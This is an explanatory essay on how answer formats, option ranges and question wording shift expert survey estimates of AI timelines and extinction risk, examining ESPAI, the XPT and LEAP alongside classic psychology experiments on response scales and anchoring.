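# How response options and scale ranges shape expert estimates of AI timelines and risk

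## What surveys about AI ask their respondents

Expert surveys are a main source of estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They may ask for a percentage, a year or a choice from a list, and the format can change the result. In an extreme case from a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

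It is hard to think of anything these respondents could have learned between the two surveys that would justify such a drop. Either one of the two medians is far from what the sample believed, or the sample had no settled belief. Surveys of AI experts rely on the same kinds of answer, so a reader who sees "a 5% chance of extinction" or "a 50% chance by 2047" needs to know how much of the figure is the experts' opinion and how much comes from the form they filled in.

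### A belief about a date

Anyone who thinks for a while about when advanced AI will arrive will spread their confidence over many years rather than pick a single date, and will probably reserve some for the possibility that it never arrives.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. At the end of 2026, an AI researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 65% by 2060 and 75% by 2100. After 2100 the probability rises slowly to 80% and stays there, because the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives. Plotted against the year, these probabilities form the researcher's cumulative distribution, a line that starts at zero, rises quickly until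 2045, then flattens out at 80%. The line can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2045.

If T is the year of arrival, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that T is no later than year t. As t grows, F(t) approaches 1 − p, where p is the probability of "never", here 0.2. The q-quantile is the year at which the curve first reaches a probability q. It can be found by going across from q on the vertical axis to the curve, then down to the years. For this researcher the 10% year is 2030 and the median, the 50% year, is 2045. Going up from 2060 to the curve and then across gives a probability of 65% by that date. The chance of arrival between two dates is the difference between the curve's heights at those dates, so HLMI has a 15% chance of arriving after 2045 but no later than 2060.

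The researcher's curve stops at 80%, so it has no 90% year. It has no average year of arrival either, because "never" is not a number. A median year exists as long as the probability of "never" is below one half, which is one reason timeline surveys report medians. In this literature, "median" also means the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order. The college graduates' 5% is a median in that second sense.

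### The forms an answer can take

No survey collects a whole curve. Each answer form picks up a few points of it, or a rough region.

- In a free-entry question the respondent writes in the answer and sees no options, as when AI researchers type in the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction. The one-in-X format is a close relative, with half of the fraction already on the page.
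- A fixed-years question supplies the dates. Respondents might state the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.
- A fixed-probabilities question supplies the probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent says how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely.
- With categories, the respondent ticks one of several bands. AI researchers have rated in this way whether AI that does nearly all research would set off a rapid acceleration of technology, and their median choice was "even chance (41-60%)".
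- A slider is a line, typically from 0% to 100%, along which the respondent drags a marker, for instance to show the chance that AI causes a catastrophe before 2100.
- Scenario questions describe a few possible futures in words. One panel of experts read accounts of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and estimated how many of their fellow panelists would, at the end of that year, pick each one as the closest match to reality.

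Surveys can ask for the probability of HLMI by fixed years or for the year by which it reaches fixed probabilities, and the two formats have produced median dates 17 years apart. The choice would hardly matter if respondents already had a complete probability curve in mind, because their answers to both questions would be points on the same curve.

Free entry can be the vaguest format for questions about dates, although it looks the most neutral. Suppose somebody asks the researcher above "When will HLMI arrive?" and leaves a blank space. The researcher could honestly answer 2045, which is the median. They could also name a year in the early 2030s, since the most likely single years are there, where the curve is steepest, at about three percentage points a year. Or they could give a later year by which they feel fairly safe in expecting HLMI. Unless the question specifies a probability, readers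 can't tell which of these the answer is.

### ESPAI, XPT and LEAP

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who recently published in leading AI venues. In the summer of 2022 it drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 took part. For the October 2023 round it added four more venues and invited around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The organisers left risk out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, and they paid respondents $50. AI Impacts said in the *FAQ* that the 2024 results would come soon. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research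 organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

Most ESPAI questions ask for a probability, a year or a choice on a scale, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). To keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes, the organisers gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive, and 774 estimated the date of full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For each timing question, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities.

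Getting from these answers to a headline date takes two further steps. Grace and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, each a year with a probability, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. They then averaged the curves year by year. The published 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is where the average curve crosses 50%. That date need not be any respondent's own median. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, their average curve stands at 50% in 2040, though neither person's median is 2040. Fitting also changes the answers. A curve with two parameters will not usually pass through all three points exactly, and every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so the fitted version of the researcher described earlier would have no 20% left for "never".

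The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked far more of its participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with experts on particular threats and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over four stages, the 169 participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with money for those who did it well. One participant later recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, on pandemics. The median final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

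Accounts of the XPT disagree about how many of its 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's full report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The opposite split comes from a mistake in the institute's forum summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The difference is too small to affect any result. Two other facts about the sample, both raised in the discussion under the institute's announcement, matter more. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard extinction risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The XPT's "median expert" is therefore drawn from an unusual group of experts.

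In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new forecasting questions to a standing panel every month and is due to run for three years. The panel has more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy work, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some of the superforecasters became known through a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Not all panelists answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

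### Faithful answers and accurate forecasts

An answer is faithful if it reports the respondent's considered belief and would not change if the organisers altered an irrelevant feature of the format. A faithful answer is not necessarily accurate, because the belief itself may be wrong.

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters in the XPT had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. There is no particular reason to doubt that these numbers reflected what the participants believed, since they had months to revise them and had to defend them to others, but they were poor forecasts. One surprise is little evidence about calibration, the match between stated probabilities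 and how often things happen, because an event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes occur. The institute also found that across four AI milestones, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for that result, although the four milestones all depended on the same fast progress in AI, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

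A forecast can be accurate without reflecting a belief. On the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute has been able to score so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

The forecasts people care about most, such as the chance of extinction by 2100, cannot be scored in time for the scores to be useful. Short-run results are not much of a substitute so far, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. Timelines have a similar problem. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know whether fixed years or fixed probabilities give more accurate dates, and they weight the two equally. Survey organisers can already test whether answers change when only the format changes. If they do, the answers cannot all reflect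 what respondents believe. Stable answers can still be uninformative, though, because someone who answers 50% to every question will also be perfectly consistent.

Grace and colleagues use "framing" for almost any difference between two versions of a question. Psychologists often use it more narrowly, for presenting the same information in positive or negative terms, as a reader remarked in the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Neither usage separates the wording of the event from the response format, and problems with the two need different remedies.

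ESPAI provides a clear example of a wording effect. In 2023, random groups of respondents each gave a percentage for one of three versions of the extinction question. AI Impacts reports a median of 5% for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years", but it was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher. All three versions used the same answer format, and a better format would not have removed the inconsistency.

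Other comparisons mix several changes. The 2023 respondents put FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, but the two questions differed in more than the definition. The HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question had no such instruction and, unlike the HLMI question, followed a series of questions about particular jobs. The drop in the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million has the same weakness as evidence about format. The institute described the same event both times, but the second time it changed the answer blank and added a list of rare events, including death by lightning at 1 in 300,000. The two medians alone do not show how much of the drop came from the blank and how much from the list.

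## Why the answer options change the answer

The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million came with several changes at once, so it can't show the effect of the answer options alone. Isolating that effect requires changing only the options, usually in a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. Psychologists were running such experiments with questions about television viewing by 1985, about three decades before the first ESPAI round.

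### The television experiment

In *Response scales* (1985), the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and three colleagues asked 132 German adults how much television they watched a day. Some ticked an answer on a list of short times and the rest on a list of long ones. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, give all the answers:

| List of short times | Share | List of long times | Share |
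|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Both lists have a boundary at two and a half hours, so we can compare the answers on either side of it. The share of people who said they watched more than that was 16.2% with the list of short times and 37.5% with the list of long times.

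The percentages fit groups of 68 and 64 people, which makes the gap 11 people against 24. That is a small sample for a famous result, and at least one replication failed. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992) put the same television question to groups of about 33 people in *Asking Difficult Questions*, and the two lists produced 9% and 10%.

The effect of the television lists held up in a much larger test. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. For the television lists, Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, was 0.49, almost exactly the original 0.50. The difference was statistically significant in only two thirds of the samples, but most samples had fewer than 150 people, and a sample of 100 would miss an effect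 of this size roughly three times in ten. It made no difference whether people took part in a laboratory or online, or in the United States or elsewhere.

Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (2006), in *Design of Web Questionnaires*, added a free-entry version and tested 2,393 people from a Dutch web panel chosen to represent the population. The share reporting more than two and a half hours was 22.0% with the list of short times, 53.6% with the list of long times and 52.1% with a blank to fill in. If the free-entry answers are a fair guide, the list of long times distorted answers very little and the list of short times distorted them a lot. For visits to the hairdresser, the free-entry answers were closer to those from the lower list. A list distorts answers less when it fits what people would have reported without it.

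Gaps like these have four main explanations. Respondents may infer from the listed options what is normal, stay close to a number they have just seen, choose a middle option when unsure, or interpret the question differently because of the options. More than one can apply at once, but each produces a pattern in the answers that the others would not.

### Learning from the list what is normal

Respondents tend to assume that whoever wrote the options knew something about the subject, so they take the middle options to be where most people belong and the end options to be for unusual cases. Schwarz and Hippler trace this to ordinary conversation, in which listeners expect a speaker to say only what is relevant. A respondent who has never counted their viewing hours, but thinks they watch about as much as anybody else, can tick something near the middle. That is between one and two hours a day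 on one list and between three and four on the other.

An expert could use the same shortcut on a question about AI. Suppose they have no exact date in mind but think of themselves as slightly more sceptical than their colleagues. If the options are "by 2028", "2029–2031", "2032–2035", "2036–2040" and "after 2040", they might go one step past the middle and tick 2036–2040. If the options are "by 2035", "2036–2050", "2051–2075", "2076–2100" and "after 2100", the same step takes them to 2076–2100, about 50 years later, even though their opinion of themselves hasn't changed.

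The list also changes how people see themselves compared with others, as we would expect if they read lists this way. In the 1985 experiment, some people used the list of short times, so they had often ticked an option near the top. They later rated television as more important in their leisure time. In a second experiment, with 79 employees, those who had used that list were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities.

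The answer options also affect how people interpret someone else's answer. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1988), in *Response Scales as Frames of Reference*, showed students a questionnaire in which a stranger had reported watching 2 to 2½ hours of television a day. The students guessed how satisfied she was with the variety of her leisure time, on a scale from 1 to 11. Their average guess was 5.3 when her answer was near the low end of a list of long times, and 3.9 when the same answer was near the high end of a list of short times. Experienced doctors made the same kind of mistake when they judged how serious a patient's symptoms were. Readers of an AI survey could easily do so too, and assume that an expert is a sceptic because the date they chose is in the second-to-last category.

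People might also know how much television they watch, see that the true answer is at the unusual end of the list, and tick something more ordinary out of embarrassment. Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, designed experiments to separate embarrassment from estimation. Embarrassment should be strongest when people report on themselves, while estimation should have the most effect when they report on someone whose habits they don't know.

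They asked 142 students at the University of Illinois about weekly viewing, again with two lists, and compared the shares reporting more than ten hours. The gap between the lists was 32 percentage points when students described their own viewing, 37 points for a close friend and 58 points for a typical student at the university. In a similar experiment on how much beer male students drank in bars, the gap was 15 points for themselves and 45 for a friend. Neither experiment was large enough to establish that the gap is wider for other people, and the two combined only just passed a lenient, one-sided significance test. In a third experiment, the list affected students who cared a lot about what others thought of them about as much as students who did not (27 points against 26), which is also evidence against embarrassment as the explanation.

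Estimation is therefore the better explanation, at least for harmless topics and anonymous questionnaires. It is also the more worrying one for AI surveys, because an expert estimating when HLMI will arrive, like a student estimating how much TV a typical student watches, has no record to consult.

### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from the figure 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. *Question Wording Matters in Measuring Frequency of Fear of Crime* (Etopio and Berthelot, 2024) recounts that the effect remained when participants knew the starting number was arbitrary and when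 they were paid for accuracy. This distinguishes anchoring from learning what is normal, because a number known to be arbitrary gives people no information about what others think or do.

The Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions, in which participants saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low before estimating a quantity. The effect size (d) was 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York, 1.79 for the population of Chicago, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest and 2.42 for the number of babies born in the United States each day. Each effect was significant in all 36 samples.

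These effects are two to five times as large as the effect of the television lists, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers deliberately chose extreme anchors and few people have much idea how many babies are born in a day. Anchors have a weaker effect when people have some experience of the subject. In a Danish experiment that Etopio and Berthelot describe, some people first said whether they had washed their hands more or less often than 3 times the day before, and others answered the same question about 30 times. The two groups then reported averages of 10.9 and 18.1 washes (d = 0.76).

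A unit of time may also act as an anchor. Etopio and Berthelot asked 561 American adults how often they had felt afraid of becoming a victim of crime. One group answered for the past 12 months, another for a typical month and a third for a typical week. Among those who had felt afraid at all, the median answers were 3, 3 and 2 times. Converted to yearly rates, the medians were 3, 36 and 104, and the averages were 10.1, 57.1 and 166.6. Etopio and Berthelot think respondents started from "once a year", "once a month" or "once a week" and adjusted upwards. The raw medians also fit a simpler explanation, that people give a small number whatever the period.

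Almost every timeline question in an AI survey contains numbers that could act as anchors, such as the dates in a fixed-years question or the first and last years on a list of options. With a list, anchoring and learning what is normal would produce the same shift, so the 1985 results cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by telling some respondents that a computer had picked the options at random. For those respondents, the gap between the lists would disappear if they had been learning from the list and remain if they had been anchoring. All these studies used lay people, so whether professionals resist anchors any better needs separate testing.

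### Settling in the middle when unsure

Some respondents may tick a middle option because they have no view and the middle feels safe. Schwarz and Hippler's review of opinion surveys reports that when researchers add a middle position between two opposed opinions, many more people choose it than would have volunteered it, and fewer people say "don't know". It seems that some of the people who choose the middle would otherwise have said "don't know".

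Respondents who drift to the middle need not believe that it is typical. They would choose it whatever numbers it contained, so answers should pile up in the middle of any list. The television experiment fits that prediction poorly. The two middle options drew 41% of the answers on the list of short times but only 12.5% on the list of long times, where most people chose the first option. Those people knew they did not watch three or four hours, even if they did not know their exact viewing time.

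Drift toward the middle option is harder to rule out where people know less. In ESPAI's question about a rapid acceleration of technology, the median choice was "even chance". Respondents may have judged the odds to be about even, or they may have picked that option because they didn't know, and the median alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers could check by offering "don't know" to a random half of the sample and seeing whether the middle band loses more people than the others.

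### Changing what the question means

When a question is vague, respondents may use the options to work out what the researcher is asking about. The standard example is *The range of response alternatives may determine the meaning of the question*, a 1988 study in which people reported how often they felt "really annoyed". People given only low-frequency options later described more extreme annoyances as typical of their experience than people given high-frequency options. They had apparently inferred that a question about something so rare must be about serious annoyances. The two groups were therefore answering different questions, and both may have answered truthfully.

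Even the numbers printed beside a scale can change the answer. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves between 0 and 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent positions. Follow-up experiments showed that "not at all successful" suggested an absence of success when it appeared next to a 0, but failure when it appeared next to a −5.

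Researchers can detect a change of meaning by asking respondents what they had in mind. Etopio and Berthelot asked people how intense their most recent fear had been, expecting those who answered for a whole year to have counted only serious scares. The intensity did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.087), even though the frequencies differed greatly. Only 177 people in the year, month and week groups had felt afraid, so the study could have missed a modest difference. An earlier study of anger, which they discuss, concluded that the period did change what people took "angry" to mean.

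Respondents may use the answer options to infer what a term such as "artificial general intelligence" means. If the last option were "after 2035", they might assume that the survey meant something not far beyond current systems, and if the options ran to 2200, they might picture something much stronger. ESPAI leaves less room for this because it defines HLMI. Asking each respondent for an example of a system that would barely qualify would show whether they had inferred a definition from the options.

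### The planning-horizon study

The closest parallel to a timeline question comes from household finance. National surveys and investment advisers ask people how far ahead they plan, but offer very different options. One American survey starts at "next day", and some advisers' questionnaires run to "more than 20 years". In *Question Design Matters*, Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2026) tested whether the options change people's answers, using 5,175 people from a nationally representative US panel. Participants said which time period mattered most in planning their saving and spending. They were randomly assigned short-range, mid-range or long-range options, or a blank to fill in. People who filled in the blank then picked the closest match to their answer from a long list.

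| Version | First option | Last option | Options beyond one year | Planned more than a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | Less than a week | Longer than next year | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Mid-range | Next month or less | Longer than 10 years | 3 of 6 | 30% |
| Long-range | Next year or less | More than 20 years | 5 of 6 | 71% |
| Free entry, then sorted | Less than a week | More than 20 years | 5 of 10 | 36% |

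Each list also had an option for people who do no financial planning, and the analysis counted them as planning a year or less ahead. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published regression coefficients. The short-range and long-range versions differ by 54 percentage points. The odds ratio is 11.6, because 17% is odds of about 0.21 to 1 and 71% is odds of about 2.4 to 1. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, since one share is about four times the other. The effect is still very large for a change in a list of options. Depending on the list, a survey organiser could report that most Americans plan more than a year ahead, or that about one in six does.

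Respondents in the study also rated how much they had thought about 12 topics while answering, including their budget, emergencies, the stock market and retirement. The ratings hardly differed between versions (d of 0.10 or less), so the options do not seem to have changed what people thought the question was about. Drift towards the middle of the list does not explain the results either, because the median respondent ticked the fourth of the six time periods on the short-range list but only the second on the other two.

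The evidence better supports the idea that respondents learn from the options what is normal. Zimmerman and colleagues also asked what "most people" would answer. The odds of naming a period longer than a year were 21 times as high in the long-range version as in the short-range one, so the options affected beliefs about other people even more than people's reports about themselves. In the Illinois television experiment, too, the lists had their largest effect on estimates for a typical student.

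But respondents used the same list to answer for themselves and for most people. If the list distorts whatever people report on it, both answers would shift, whether or not one caused the other. And if respondents treat the list as a guide to what is typical, someone who ticks a low option on the long-range list ought to conclude that they plan less far ahead than others, and perhaps that they should do better. Yet the versions hardly differed in how many people thought their own horizon too short (d of 0.11 or less). Anchoring also remains possible, because no version of the question showed numbers that respondents knew to be arbitrary.

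The lists differ in range and also in the number of options beyond one year, which rises from one to three to five. Dividing a range into more options can itself shift answers, an effect called partition dependence, so the 54 points reflect both differences. A real survey would combine them too, because a list that extends further into the future usually has more options there.

Zimmerman and colleagues treat the free-entry version as the closest to how people naturally think, and recommend the mid-range options partly because their results came closest to it. They also checked which version best predicted people's finances. But the free-entry version relied on a list too. The 36% comes from people sorting their own written answers afterwards into ten time periods, plus a no-planning option. The sorting was probably harmless for somebody who had written "two years", but somebody who had written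 "until the kids leave home" or "paycheck to paycheck" had to turn that into a time period, and the list could suggest what was normal. The median answer after sorting was "the next year", the fifth of the ten periods. That may well be what people meant, but drift towards the middle of the list would have led to the same answer.

Respondents also found the free-entry question harder to answer, and nearly all of the 52 people who skipped the question were in that group. They made up only a few percent of the group, too few to explain the differences between versions. The results would be more convincing if independent coders had classified the written answers without seeing which list each respondent chose from, and if the coders' classifications had matched the respondents' own.

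### Why forecasts of AI are exposed

Response options affect answers more when people have less information to base an answer on. Toepoel and colleagues asked about four activities and found the largest effect for watching television, which people do often and barely remember, and the smallest for days spent on holiday, which people can recall and count. Schwarz and Hippler report that the effect of the response options for television viewing disappeared when respondents could first refresh their memory, for instance by browsing through a programme guide.

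Question difficulty has a similar effect even when memory is equally good. Bless and colleagues asked some of their 133 participants how often they did something, and others what share of a total it made up, such as television's share of their leisure time. The second kind of question is harder because people have to estimate two quantities and divide one by the other. For drinking coffee, the gap between the two lists was 3 percentage points with the simple question and 56 with the harder one. For buying clothes, it was 21 points and 64. The gap also grew for the other three activities, though for television only from 1 point to 12.

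Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that many people have no planning horizon in mind before a survey and form one while answering. If so, they base it partly on the listed options, and there is no earlier answer for those options to distort.

Forecasts of AI seem to meet all of these conditions. Nobody can remember the arrival of HLMI or look up its date. The question is also difficult in Bless and colleagues' sense. To give the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving, a researcher has to judge how fast the technology is moving, imagine what could delay it, and turn the result into a point on a probability curve. Most have probably never had a reason to work out that year. The 17-year difference between median dates from fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions is what one would expect if many respondents formed their answers on the spot.

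This is an inference from studies of television, coffee and household budgets, and it may apply less to AI researchers. They hear and argue about timelines constantly, and many probably have a date that they give whenever someone asks. A rehearsed date may make them less sensitive to the answer options, as the programme guide did for television viewers, but only on the question they have rehearsed. Somebody who always says "around 2035" has a ready answer to "When?", but not necessarily to "What is the chance by 2030?" or "In which year does the chance reach 90%?"

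How much the answer options influence experts probably depends more on their preparation than on their job title. ESPAI respondents had about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire, while XPT participants had months. Other things being equal, ESPAI's answers should depend more on the options and numbers respondents were shown.

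## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Respondents to ESPAI's timeline questions type numbers into blank fields instead of choosing from a list. The organisers print three probabilities beside those fields in the version that asks for years, and three dates in the version that asks for probabilities.

### One curve, two questions

Someone with a settled belief would give consistent answers to both versions. The AI researcher described earlier gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045. At the end of 2026, that researcher would say "19 years" when asked how long it will take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 19 years. Based on the same forecast, the researcher would give HLMI a little over a 25% chance within 10 years, a little over 50% within 20 years and about two thirds within 40 years.

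The rule also holds for a group whose members disagree. For any year t and probability q, a person's curve F(t) is at least q if and only if the q-quantile, the year the curve first reaches q, is no later than t. So the share of a group that gives HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years has to equal the share that puts the 50% point no more than 20 years away, and the medians have to match too. People who think HLMI will never arrive fit the rule as well, since their 50% point is later than any date. Averages need not match, and some of ESPAI's run to hundreds of thousands of years because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years.

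With random halves as large as ESPAI's, chance alone would rarely make the two shares differ by more than about five percentage points.

### What the two halves of ESPAI answered

In 2023, 875 people wrote in years for HLMI and 837 wrote in probabilities. Grace and colleagues kept each person on one format for the whole questionnaire, to avoid confusion, so nobody answered the same question both ways. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and published the raw answers, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

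| Milestone | Group that wrote in years | Group that wrote in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

For HLMI, the 10% and 50% points were both twice as far away in the group asked for probabilities as in the group asked for years. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after curve fitting, with the 50% point at 34 years for the probability format and 17 for the year format.

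The gap also appears far from the median. Among those who wrote in years, the respondent more sceptical than 85% of the group put a 10% chance 20 years away, while the equivalent respondent among those who wrote in probabilities gave 10% for 40 years. The gap is smaller at the optimistic end, with a 50% chance after 7 years in one group and 10 in the other.

The published 50% date of 2047 was 24 years away at the time, which falls between the results from the two formats and matches neither. The combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, less than the 17-year gap between the formats in 2023. That shift does not depend on the format, though, because even the later 2023 result, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

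The median FAOL answers of a 50% chance in 70 years and a 10% chance within 50 years could lie on the same probability curve. The medians conflict directly only at 10%, which the group asked for years reached after 40 years and the group asked for probabilities reached after 50. The gap between formats was larger among optimists. Among respondents asked for years, the one more optimistic than 85% of the group reached 50% after 20 years and 90% after 35. The equivalent respondent asked for probabilities gave only 30% for 20 years and 60% for 50 years.

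The second group was asked about FAOL only up to 50 years ahead, and at least half of the group gave it a probability of 10% or less by then. Their answers therefore don't show where the median respondent would have put the 50% point. For many respondents, the published FAOL date of 2116 relies on a fitted curve that extends far beyond those 50 years.

Retail work is probably more familiar to respondents than HLMI, but Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson has the same gap. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 was 50%, and a quarter gave 30% or less, so between half and three quarters gave at least even odds. Among people who gave years, at least 85% gave at least even odds by 2043. The first group's median probability for 2073 was 90%, but at least 85% of the second group gave a year well before 2073 for a 90% chance.

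### Tasks against occupations

ESPAI contains another large gap, between its forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. The answer format does not explain this gap, which appears in both formats. In the 2023 survey, the published 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years apart. The dates were 2061 and 2138 in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022. In 2023, people who answered in years put the 50% point 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL, and people who answered in probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance and FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years.

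The 20-year figures are a fair comparison, but the last-date figures are not, because the HLMI question ends at 40 years and the FAOL question at 50. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40-year endpoint got into an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it so results would stay comparable over time.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski argues that the two questions should in principle get the same forecast. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ.

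The questions that came just before may well explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. The FAOL group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), and forecast its date. Someone who has just forecast that physicists will be replaceable in 80 years cannot consistently forecast that all occupations will be automatable in 30. The HLMI group was not asked to consider the hardest case. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered.

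The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which only the HLMI group read, would also make HLMI estimates earlier, but it is unlikely to account for 69 years. To separate the two effects, the organisers could ask one random group the FAOL question without the questions about jobs, and another the FAOL question with the instruction about disruption added.

Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

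### The same comparison in other surveys

The fixed-years format produced later dates in all three ESPAI rounds with published results (2016, 2022 and 2023). AI Impacts has kept both formats because answers in the early rounds depended on the format.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed AI researchers in 2019 about a slightly different milestone, machines that can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Of the 289 people in the analysis, 139 gave years and 150 gave probabilities. Giving years made timelines about 43% shorter. The paper reports 57%, but that is a misreading of the regression coefficient, which is −0.570 on a logarithmic scale. Since e to the power −0.570 is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% as long. Given the standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 17% to 61%.

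Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. That correction is meant for a search through many possible predictors, so it seems too strict for an effect that the 2016 survey had already found and that the researchers tested by random assignment.

They also went back to 49 people from the 2016 survey and asked them the original HLMI question in the same format. In 2019, the 27 who answered in years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. The 22 who answered in probabilities gave a median of 10% for the same 40 years. The first group's answers had hardly moved since 2016 (p = 0.86), while the second group's had become later (p = 0.03), with the median probability for 40 years falling from 22% to 10%. The groups are small, and one significant result beside one insignificant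 result does not prove that the two trends differ. Still, anyone tracking opinion with only one format would have reached a different conclusion about those three years depending on which format they used.

One survey found no gap. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as perceiving or feeling pain. After curve fitting, the two formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.88). The researchers' raw medians mostly agree too:

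- Those given fixed dates put the chance at 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.
- Those given fixed probabilities chose 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%.

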